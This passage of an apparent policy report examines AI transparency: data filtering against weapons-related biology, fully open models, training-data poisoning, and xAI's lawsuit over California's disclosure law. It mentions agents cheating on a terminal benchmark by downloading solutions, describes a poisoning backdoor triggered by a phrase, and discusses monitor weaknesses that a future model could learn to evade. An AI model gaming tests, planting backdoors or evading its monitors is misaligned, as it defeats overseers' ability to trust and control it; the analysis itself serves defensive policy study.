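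The team first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words. Such documents made up 8.4% of those in the main training stage. One version of the filter removed them all, while a weaker version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones. Even with the classifier, filtering increased the computation for training by less than 1%.

The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The team excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without being shown the others. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

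| Documents removed | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Same subject, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| all that contain two or more listed terms | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| only those the classifier also rejected | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the second score to about the level of guessing and hardly affected general ability. The multiple-choice score stayed well above 25%, possibly because the models had learned tricks for choosing between options. Even the unfiltered model knew fairly little, so filtering could not lower the score by much.

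The team then attacked the models by training them on scientific papers about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. Those safeguards also wore off quickly when the team trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could easily train the models for longer. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power.

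Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information they were given: the filtered models did well when the questions came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, did help. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Filtering also seems to work poorly against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, perhaps because these don't depend on precise facts from a small number of documents.

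The team released the models, many checkpoints and the code, so other researchers can study what caused these results. It withheld the documents it had filtered out, as a precaution.

### The main projects

The table lists the main fully open models of the past year or so.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Ai2 | 7 billion and 32 billion | all datasets released |
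| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Swiss public research institutions | 8 billion and 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens for version 1.0, then 4 trillion more for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one |
| K2-Horizon (September 2026) | Institute of Foundation Models | six models, 0.9 billion to 375 billion | 5 trillion to 22 trillion tokens in pretraining; 21.6 terabytes released |
| Olmicro (November 2026) | Ai2 | five models, 275 million to 2.7 billion | fully open |

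Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the smallest of these as models that researchers can study with modest computing power. The largest K2-Horizon model is more than five times the size of the larger Apertus model. But larger models don't always perform better. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2's 32-billion-parameter base model outperformed the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Fully open models are usually further behind, as *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. K2-Horizon has narrowed the gap. In the K2 Team's comparison with four leading open-weight models, its largest model came first on two benchmarks and second on eight more.

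It also beat two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on a test of banking tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal, it scored 70.2%, against 80.9% for Luna and 80.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On CritPt, a set of hard physics problems, it scored 8.6%, while the three closed models scored between 17% and 23%. The comparison doesn't include OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so these figures understate the distance from the frontier.

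The K2 Team also disclosed that it had another model review the 500 successful attempts behind its terminal score. The model classified 24 of them as cheating, for example by downloading the solution. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 66.9%.

Even K2-Horizon depends on models whose training data is secret. Other models generated about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data, and much of this came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When GPT-OSS generated programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!" The team deleted the phrase, but less obvious patterns could have passed into K2-Horizon. Researchers can look for these patterns in the released text, but they can't trace them to the training data of the models that generated it.

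### Can open projects replace disclosure by frontier developers?

Open projects show that detailed disclosure is possible. The K2 Team lists the public datasets it prepared for pretraining, with approximate token counts, such as 1.77 trillion tokens of code from RefineCode. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives no such counts. Eric Xing, who founded the institute behind K2-Horizon, said the release should show that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive", according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. But the release is also part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a centre for AI, and a company that has to recover its costs from the model might find it much harder to be as open.

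It is less clear how far findings from open models apply to frontier ones. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23.6 billion parameters for each token and read about 17 trillion tokens before post-training. By the standard approximation, this took

6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations,

or about one-fortieth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Each model in the biology experiment took about 3 × 10^22, roughly 3,000 times less than the threshold.

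Some evidence suggests that filtering still works in bigger models. *DETER* (2026), a study of a related technique, cites work by Rathi and Radford, who found that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents became more effective with scale. Less encouragingly, Moonshot's Kimi remained good at hacking after the company filtered its data. The two results don't contradict each other, because they involve different subjects and different tests. A strong programmer can probably work out a lot about hacking without reading about it, but few people could deduce the facts of virology from general knowledge. A frontier model may also be better at deducing facts that a small model would lack.

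Open experiments also can't reveal what a particular company did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that most frontier developers use basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found several developers that had mentioned filtering publicly, but none that explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. The experiment gives outsiders good questions to ask. A frontier developer could answer many of them by training two small models on its own data, one with the filter and one without, and publishing the difference.

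### Public computing

Such experiments need computing power that many universities don't have. Suppose a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. One training run in the biology experiment would take about 22,000 processor-hours and cost about $44,000. A run at California's computing threshold would cost about $140 million. A public programme could therefore pay for many small controlled experiments but would struggle to reproduce a frontier model.

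Researchers have already used public computers for some of the work described here. The Swiss team trained Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer at CSCS, and O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks on Isambard, a British cluster. A company, CoreWeave, donated the processors that O'Brien's group used to develop its filters.

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, data and models that belong to federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2025 the pilot had served more than 400 research teams, with support from 14 agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. It is now becoming a permanent programme. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer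 Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre.

This funding is $7 million a year for management, and under the terms in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (NAIRR), it cannot be used to buy infrastructure or pay for research. NAIRR therefore still needs other organizations' computers. GovExec (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its private partners. A researcher who wants to test a company's claims may prefer not to depend on that company for computing power.

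CalCompute, California's proposed public cloud computing cluster, is at a much earlier stage. SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium, including academics, labour representatives and consumer advocates, to plan it. The state would own the platform and, if possible, house it within the University of California. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the plan depends on the legislature funding it. The consortium's framework, which is only a plan for building the cluster, is due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026 the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

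### The case against releasing everything

Copyright is one reason for caution about publishing training data. A company that secretly trains on a book has already taken a legal risk, and publishing the dataset would give the author evidence of the copying and a second instance of it to object to. The K2 Team released its own datasets under open licences but did not redistribute the public collections or multilingual text it had also used. An open licence on a collection doesn't necessarily cover the rights to every web page in it.

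The Swiss team leaves out restrictively licensed material and publishes a list of its datasets, with their versions and licences, so that others can download them from the source. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, is stricter. Its roughly 8 terabytes of text are all either in the public domain or openly licensed. Both approaches reduce legal risk but leave developers with less text to train on.

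Developers also can't recall weights once they have released them. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can change the filters or withdraw the model, but with an open model it can only ask people to stop using their copies. The Swiss team makes users accept a policy before they download Apertus, which lets it send them updates, but it can't force anyone to install them. The dangerous abilities of open models are growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarized a report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

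Both objections are much weaker against describing a model than against releasing it. For instance, the K2 Team's list of public datasets contains no copyrighted writing, and nobody could use it to run a model.

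## Can disclosure help attackers?

A description of a model isn't enough to run it, but it could help someone attack or misuse the model. Google gave this reason for withholding details of its training data. The objection is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others, depending on who could misuse the information, how much it adds to what they could already find out, and who would be worse off without it.

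### Data sources

Google was worried about poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a developer is likely to collect it. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they are trained on more data.

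Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

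The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. The team found the same pattern when it poisoned later training to make models comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

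These models were much smaller than frontier models, and the team did not test whether a backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The study makes poisoning look more practical, but it does not show that naming sources helps attackers. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the data themselves, so they did not measure what an attacker would gain from a published list. An attacker without a list can spread documents more widely. If only one in ten reached the training data, the attacker would need about 2,500 documents instead of 250, which is more work but not much of a barrier. Secrecy is therefore a weak defence, especially for sources as well known as Common Crawl.

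Naming a source helps an attacker most if the source is small, little known and open to contributions from strangers, and if the developer will use it again. A training-data summary published at a model's release can help only with attacks on later models. Belfield suggests that, before training, developers describe their datasets and any steps against poisoning, either publicly or only to trusted partners. For sources that strangers can edit, telling only trusted partners is safer until the developer has collected the data.

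Rights holders still need the names, and outside researchers who can search the data may find poisoned text that the developer missed. A developer has a better reason to withhold its exact filter rules, because an attacker could write documents that evade them.

### Test results and exact thresholds

A criminal might choose a model because its developer reports that it is good at hacking or biology, but anyone with an account can already compare released models, and nobody can learn to do the task from a score. The more sensitive information is in the test questions, the model's best answers, and the analysis of which parts of a dangerous project the model makes easier.

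Officials need some of the analysis of how models could help attackers so they can prepare for an attack. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying ways its models could contribute to novel chemical and biological weapons and share them with policymakers. It gives the public a general description of the threshold.

Security is a poor reason for keeping a threshold vague. An attacker gains very little from knowing the score at which a company adds safeguards, but the public needs that score to check the company's decision. Anthropic's stated reason for being imprecise is different: it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It does publish numbers for its automated research threshold, which a model reaches if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more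 than about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

Some related numbers should stay secret, but that does not justify hiding the safety threshold. For example, if a company published how many suspicious requests trigger an account review, a user could stop just short of that number.

### Safeguards and model weights

Attackers can make more direct use of details about safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic published how much of its internal traffic its monitors check but withheld specific weaknesses, including simple ways to disable the monitoring, to keep them out of search engines and training data. The training data concern is unusual because the potential attacker is a future model, which could learn from the report how to avoid its own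 monitors.

The public needs to know how much the monitors cover and how often they fail. Outside assessors also need to know the monitors' weaknesses so they can judge whether the company has fixed them.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so criminals and foreign intelligence services have good reason to study how a company protects its weights. Anthropic's August report lists ten protections, such as limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. A competent thief would learn little from the list, because these are familiar security measures and Anthropic had already named some of them in May 2025.

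Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten protections without identifying which six. This is reasonable, since a thief would most like to know where a protection doesn't fully apply. But the public can't tell whether the caveats are minor, so somebody outside the company has to read them.

Belfield proposes that companies tell the public only whether their security is good enough to meet their commitments. They would also tell governments which of RAND's five security levels they had reached and what measures they used. But telling the public only that security is adequate gives them too little information. A general list of security measures, like Anthropic's, at least lets an independent security expert notice if a standard protection is missing.

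Some facts are also hard to hide. Belfield points out that the location of a very large training cluster will become increasingly obvious, partly because satellite images can show its power supply. Leaving the location out of a report would then do little to stop a capable attacker.

### Weaknesses that defenders can't see

Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Attackers often find a flaw even when it is kept secret, while the people who could have fixed it or protected themselves don't know it exists.

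Souly and colleagues used a similar argument to justify publishing their study. They argued that publication should help defenders more than attackers, because a poisoner has to act first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. They still withheld code and data that might have made an attack easier.

Other developers can gain from disclosure, as a failure at Anthropic shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

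Anthropic closed the gap in April and disclosed it in August, partly so that other developers would check for the same fault. By then attackers could no longer use the gap at Anthropic, though they might have tried the same approach elsewhere. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms in its previous risk report, in February. If the company had published a list of everyone its filters covered, a reader might have asked about contractors sooner.

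The case against secrecy applies only partly to biology. A developer can often repair a model's filters for every user at once, because they are software. Protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer, because vaccines and treatments may take months or years to develop, if they can be developed at all. A report that explained how to overcome an obstacle to making a biological weapon could still help attackers long after defenders had read it.

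Developers can disclose how well their biological safeguards work while restricting access to the biological details, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their filtering experiment.

Even in software, openness works best when defenders can act before attackers do. As models get better at turning published fixes into attacks, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox, developers will have a stronger case for waiting to publish the details of a fix until users have installed it.

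### Marked redactions

A company can often publish a summary, give officials and assessors the details, and release more once it has fixed the problem. Sharing the details confidentially is also risky, because each additional office that holds them could leak them. California requires its Office of Emergency Services to restrict summaries of risk from internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

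The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also lets developers redact the frameworks and transparency reports they must publish when this is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

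This prevents a developer from quietly deleting a passage, but the developer initially decides what is "necessary". It also doesn't have to describe a redaction in more detail than the reason for secrecy permits, so a vague label might be enough.

The vetoed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol and required developers to keep it for as long as the model was available, plus five years. By contrast, SB 53's redaction clause doesn't specify who can demand the full text. If its five-year retention period runs from publication, a developer could discard the text while people were still using the model.

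Anthropic's risk reports are useful examples of marked redactions, but they don't show how California would apply its rule, because Anthropic publishes them under its voluntary policy and has a separate framework for SB 53. Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, which may be "very high-level". At least 200 employees see the full report. Anthropic also asks outside reviewers whether the redactions are reasonable and whether the redacted text affects any disagreement they have with the company.

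METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the report's five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and only one as protecting public safety. METR broadly agreed with all five, but thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. It also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. Security was therefore a minor reason for secrecy in that report, at least by number of redactions (the next section covers trade secrets).

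Redaction labels don't always tell readers much about what was removed. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a footnote to a discussion of earlier models reads only "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection." The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists one appendix as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell its subject from the title.

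Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 review the August report and published the model's criticisms. According to The Next Web, one criticism was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was especially informative about how well its models follow their developers' intentions, when it could have published an abstract version. Publishing an abstract version is usually better than removing a whole passage, because readers can learn what kind of failure occurred without learning how to repeat it.

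### A worked decision

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, on 100 problems from laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The model solves 62, and specialists solve 40 on average. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 50. The 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 52 to 72, so even the low end is above the threshold.

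The developer adds filters. Testers then make 100 attempts to get past them, and three succeed by exploiting the same weakness. The developer could divide the information as follows.

| Information | Public | Officials | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score, specialists' score and threshold | at release | before release | before release |
| How testers drew out the model's abilities | general description | general description, with more on request | full method |
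| Problems and the model's answers | no | only biosecurity staff who need them | vetted biologists, on secure computers |
| Parts of the work where the model helps most | no | before release | before release |
| Three successes in 100 attempts to pass the filters | at release | before release | before release |
| The weakness in the filters | general description after the repair | immediate warning, without the method | full details immediately |

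The public learns that the model is dangerous without safeguards and that the filters are imperfect. An attacker learns that a weakness existed, but not what it was. The success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because three successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to more than 8%.

Officials learn which parts of the work the model makes easier, so they can decide where to strengthen other defences. They can do this without knowing how to get past the filters, but the assessors need that method to confirm that the repair works. The assessors should also check that the problems were a fair test and that the developer hasn't cited public safety as a reason to withhold an embarrassing result.

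The developer should repair the weakness before release and set a date for describing it publicly, because without a date a short delay could become permanent. If the repair fails, the developer should postpone the release, since other people could find the same weakness even if the developer kept quiet.

The decision would be different for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded it could run it without the filters. A published score of 62 might then lead attackers to a model they could use. But hiding the score would give little protection, since other people could run similar tests. The developer should instead reconsider releasing the weights.

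For the closed model, the public report could mark the missing material with a note such as: "We removed the test problems, the model's answers and our analysis of where it helps most, because they could help someone make a biological weapon. Outside assessors have read the removed material, and their review includes their opinion of this redaction."

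## Does disclosure cost developers their trade secrets or improve competition?

Developers withhold information to protect intellectual property as well as security. Most of the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report, for example, were about intellectual property. xAI has asked federal courts to block AB 2013, California's training-data law, because it believes the law would reveal its trade secrets to rivals. But a well-known argument in economics is that good companies should want to disclose, because buyers will think badly of any that don't.

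### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, each company knows the quality of its own product, and disclosure is free and always truthful. Buyers pay a silent company a price equal to the average quality of all silent companies' products.

If every company stays silent, buyers pay 50, the average quality. A company with a quality of 80 can earn 80 by disclosing, so it and every other company above 50 disclose. The average among the silent companies then falls to 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from disclosing.

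Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the process stops early if disclosure has a cost, such as giving useful information to competitors. (Verrecchia was writing about managers and investors, so applying the result to AI is an analogy.) Call the cost c, and suppose that companies below some quality t stay silent. Buyers pay them t/2, the average of their qualities. A company exactly at t earns the same whether it discloses or not, so

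t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure | Companies that stay silent | What buyers pay them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | only the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | all | 50 |

If disclosure costs 10, a company with a quality of 25 earns 15 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent, so it discloses. If disclosure costs 30, the same company would lose 5 by disclosing and earn 30 by staying silent, so it stays silent.

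A law that forced every company in this market to disclose wouldn't save buyers money on average, because they already pay a fair average price. It would move money from weaker companies to stronger ones, and every company would bear the cost of disclosing. Disclosure creates value only if it helps buyers find products that suit them better or leads companies to improve their products because buyers can see the difference. Both are plausible for AI, since a hospital and a games studio need models that are good at different things.

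### Why AI companies stay silent anyway

Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on buyers being able to trust what a company discloses. Customers can't inspect a closed model's training data, so a company with mediocre data can call it diverse and high-quality, just as a company with excellent data would. Laws against false advertising deter outright lies but do little about vague praise.

For competition to reward disclosure, buyers also have to notice when developers withhold information, and care about it. IBM scored much higher than OpenAI in the 2025 transparency index, yet far more people use OpenAI's models. Most customers probably judge a model by trying it.

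Another problem is that Verrecchia's cost is the same for every company, while an AI developer with unusually good data may have the most to lose by describing it. Suppose a company that discloses loses 60% of what its quality would earn. The best company, at 100, would keep only 40, less than the 50 it earns when everyone is silent, so nobody would go first. Buyers could then learn nothing from silence about whether a model was good. If the loss were 40% instead, the best company would keep 60, so it would disclose and the process would start again.

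Copyright gives companies a reason to keep their data sources secret that has little to do with quality. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that training on the authors' books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Its liability depended on where it got the books, which a list of data sources would help authors find out.

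Fear of lawsuits can also make other companies less open. Suppose half the companies at every level of quality have undisputed data and face a cost of 10, while the other half have disputed data and face a cost of 30. Buyers can't tell which is which. If they pay silent companies a price p, companies with undisputed data disclose above p + 10 and the others disclose above p + 30. The price has to equal the average quality of all the companies that remain silent:

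p = [(p + 10)² + (p + 30)²] / [2(2p + 40)], which gives p ≈ 22.

Companies with undisputed data now stay silent if their quality is below about 32, although they would disclose above 20 if everyone's data were undisputed. Buyers know that some silent companies have good products and are silent only because they fear being sued, so they pay silent companies more, which benefits mediocre companies.

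### xAI's case against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company has since become SpaceXAI, though the courts still use the old name.

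In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional claims.

xAI argues first that California would be taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. For example, it says many developers might train on courts' own websites, but one that also used Justia, a legal information site, could have an advantage until its rivals found out. xAI also says that the sizes of its datasets would help rivals see what they lacked, and that its cleaning methods would show them which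 data it considers most useful.

xAI calls this an outright taking, because a secret is worthless as property once everyone knows it. Its fallback is that the law interferes too much with its investments. The company began building models in spring 2023, but legislators introduced the bill only in January 2024 and made it cover models released since 2022.

Second, xAI claims that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. It relies partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the strictest test to a law that made social media companies report their content-moderation policies. But that law required companies to report how they handled contested categories such as hate speech, while AB 2013 mostly asks for plainer facts, such as when a company collected its data. xAI also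 argues that the exemptions for security, aircraft and defence systems favour some viewpoints over others. This argument is weak because a system for flying aircraft doesn't express a viewpoint.

Third, xAI claims that the law is too vague to follow. In its complaint, it asks whether a company could name "the Internet" as a source or would have to list particular sites, such as the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. In the motion, xAI adds that it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages.

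### The judge's refusal

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its claims. He rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue yet, partly because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against the company.

Bernal accepted that details of a dataset could in principle be trade secrets. But PPC Land explains that xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI had also acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

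The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. How much California has to prove depends on which test the courts apply.

| Test | Who favours it | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | xAI | serve a compelling interest and fit it closely |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Judge Bernal | directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* test | California and its supporters | require only factual, uncontroversial statements, without being unjustified or too burdensome |

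Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and so applied the intermediate test. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the judge's example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But the judge also thought that further evidence might show the summaries to be of limited use, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim.

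Bernal was less receptive to the vagueness claim. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty, and the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of topics.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In May it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied in July that facts which help consumers choose between models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In September xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

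The judges heard the case on November 18. They appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to a Reuters report cited in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

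The court had not ruled by November 28. The law stays in force in the meantime, and the original case is on hold. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so xAI could lose the appeal and still win the case later with better evidence about its own data.

The climate decision shows that the court can also block only part of a law. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, but that California may require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court might likewise uphold AB 2013's questions about sources and dates but block the one about how the data serves the system's purpose, which requires an explanation more than a fact.

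A broad free-speech ruling for xAI could also threaten the safety disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) argues that laws such as California's SB 53 are safer from a challenge like xAI's because they deal with catastrophic harm and let companies withhold trade secrets. That exemption should help against a property claim, but it would help much less against a free-speech claim, which doesn't require the information to be secret.

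### How strong is the trade-secret claim?

xAI very likely has valuable secrets about its data, but that doesn't mean it has to reveal them in a high-level summary. Hattingh imagines that xAI has found a better rule for filtering datasets. It could tell the public that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. Similarly, AB 2013 doesn't ask how a company divides its data between pretraining and later training, which might be a real secret.

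Other companies' behaviour also weakens the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without going to court, and OpenAI's is very short. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects that if California accepts summaries like these, xAI would have to show why its own would reveal more. xAI can fairly reply that the state hasn't said whether such short summaries are enough. The attorney general could settle much of the dispute by publishing an example of an acceptable summary.

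xAI has also published at least one summary of training content under EU law. Anything in that summary is public in California too, so xAI can no longer claim it as a secret.

The earlier court decisions are mixed. In *Monsanto*, which concerned safety data on pesticides, the Supreme Court found that disclosure could be a taking only for data the company had submitted while federal law expressly promised confidentiality. California never made xAI such a promise. The best precedent for xAI is probably *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring a list of each cigarette brand's ingredients, in order of quantity, which the state could then publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The tobacco case shows that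 even an ingredient list can reveal too much, but a ranked list for each brand is much closer to a recipe than OpenAI's summary is.

On the evidence so far, xAI's trade-secret claim is weak against the kind of summary companies now publish. OpenAI's summary, for example, protects its secrets largely because it contains so little detail. The claim would be much stronger if California demanded every source and its share of the data. The state answers the trade-secret claim by stressing how general the summaries are, but this makes the free-speech claim harder to answer, because there it has to show that the summaries give consumers useful information.

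### What rivals learn

Rivals do copy useful details. In 2019 OpenAI disclosed that it had built WebText, the dataset for its GPT-2 model, from web pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Starting from that one-sentence description, outside researchers soon rebuilt the dataset as OpenWebText, and Facebook used their version that same year to train its RoBERTa model. By contrast, competitors would learn little from xAI's California disclosure, which names broad groups such as public internet data.

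Copying can be good for competition because a newcomer that knows which data works can catch up sooner and give buyers another choice. But companies would spend less on finding good data if rivals could use it immediately. This risk is greatest for data that anyone can collect. If a developer has an exclusive licence for a newspaper's archive, rivals that learn about the deal still can't use the archive.

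Disclosure can also show whether a few companies control the most important data. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that joined a brief for California, lists market concentration among the problems that basic disclosures could reveal. To show concentration well, summaries would need to name the owners of large licensed collections, and most don't name them.

### What buyers learn

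xAI argues that consumers care how well a model works, so tests of its performance are more useful to them than facts about its data. This is probably true of most people who want help with an email. But a model can do well on a test because it has already seen the questions. In MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), such contamination is one of the problems that researchers warn undisclosed data can conceal. AB 2013 doesn't ask about it directly, though, and a general list of sources would rarely expose it.

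Professional buyers have more specific needs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology mentions financial advisers, who have duties to their clients, and people who buy software for regulated industries. The largest buyers can demand answers before signing a contract, so a public summary is more useful to a small clinic with no bargaining power.

Some sellers offer protection instead of information. The nonprofit's brief cites announcements in which Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promise to defend certain customers against copyright claims. Grossman's 1981 paper covered warranties as well as disclosure, because a seller with a good product can afford to guarantee it. A promise of legal defense lets a business worry less about where the data came from, but it doesn't help a clinic find out whether a model has learned enough about children's medicine.

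### What rights holders learn

An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on her drawings might learn a dataset's name and collection dates from the summary California law requires. Popular AI points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so she would have a place to start looking but probably no proof.

Rights holders who sue can often get much more information than public summaries provide. Courts can issue orders that let one side's lawyers examine sensitive material without making it public. xAI cites one such order, which protects training data in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, as evidence that the information is valuable. But an author needs some reason to sue in the first place, so confidential access can't replace public summaries.

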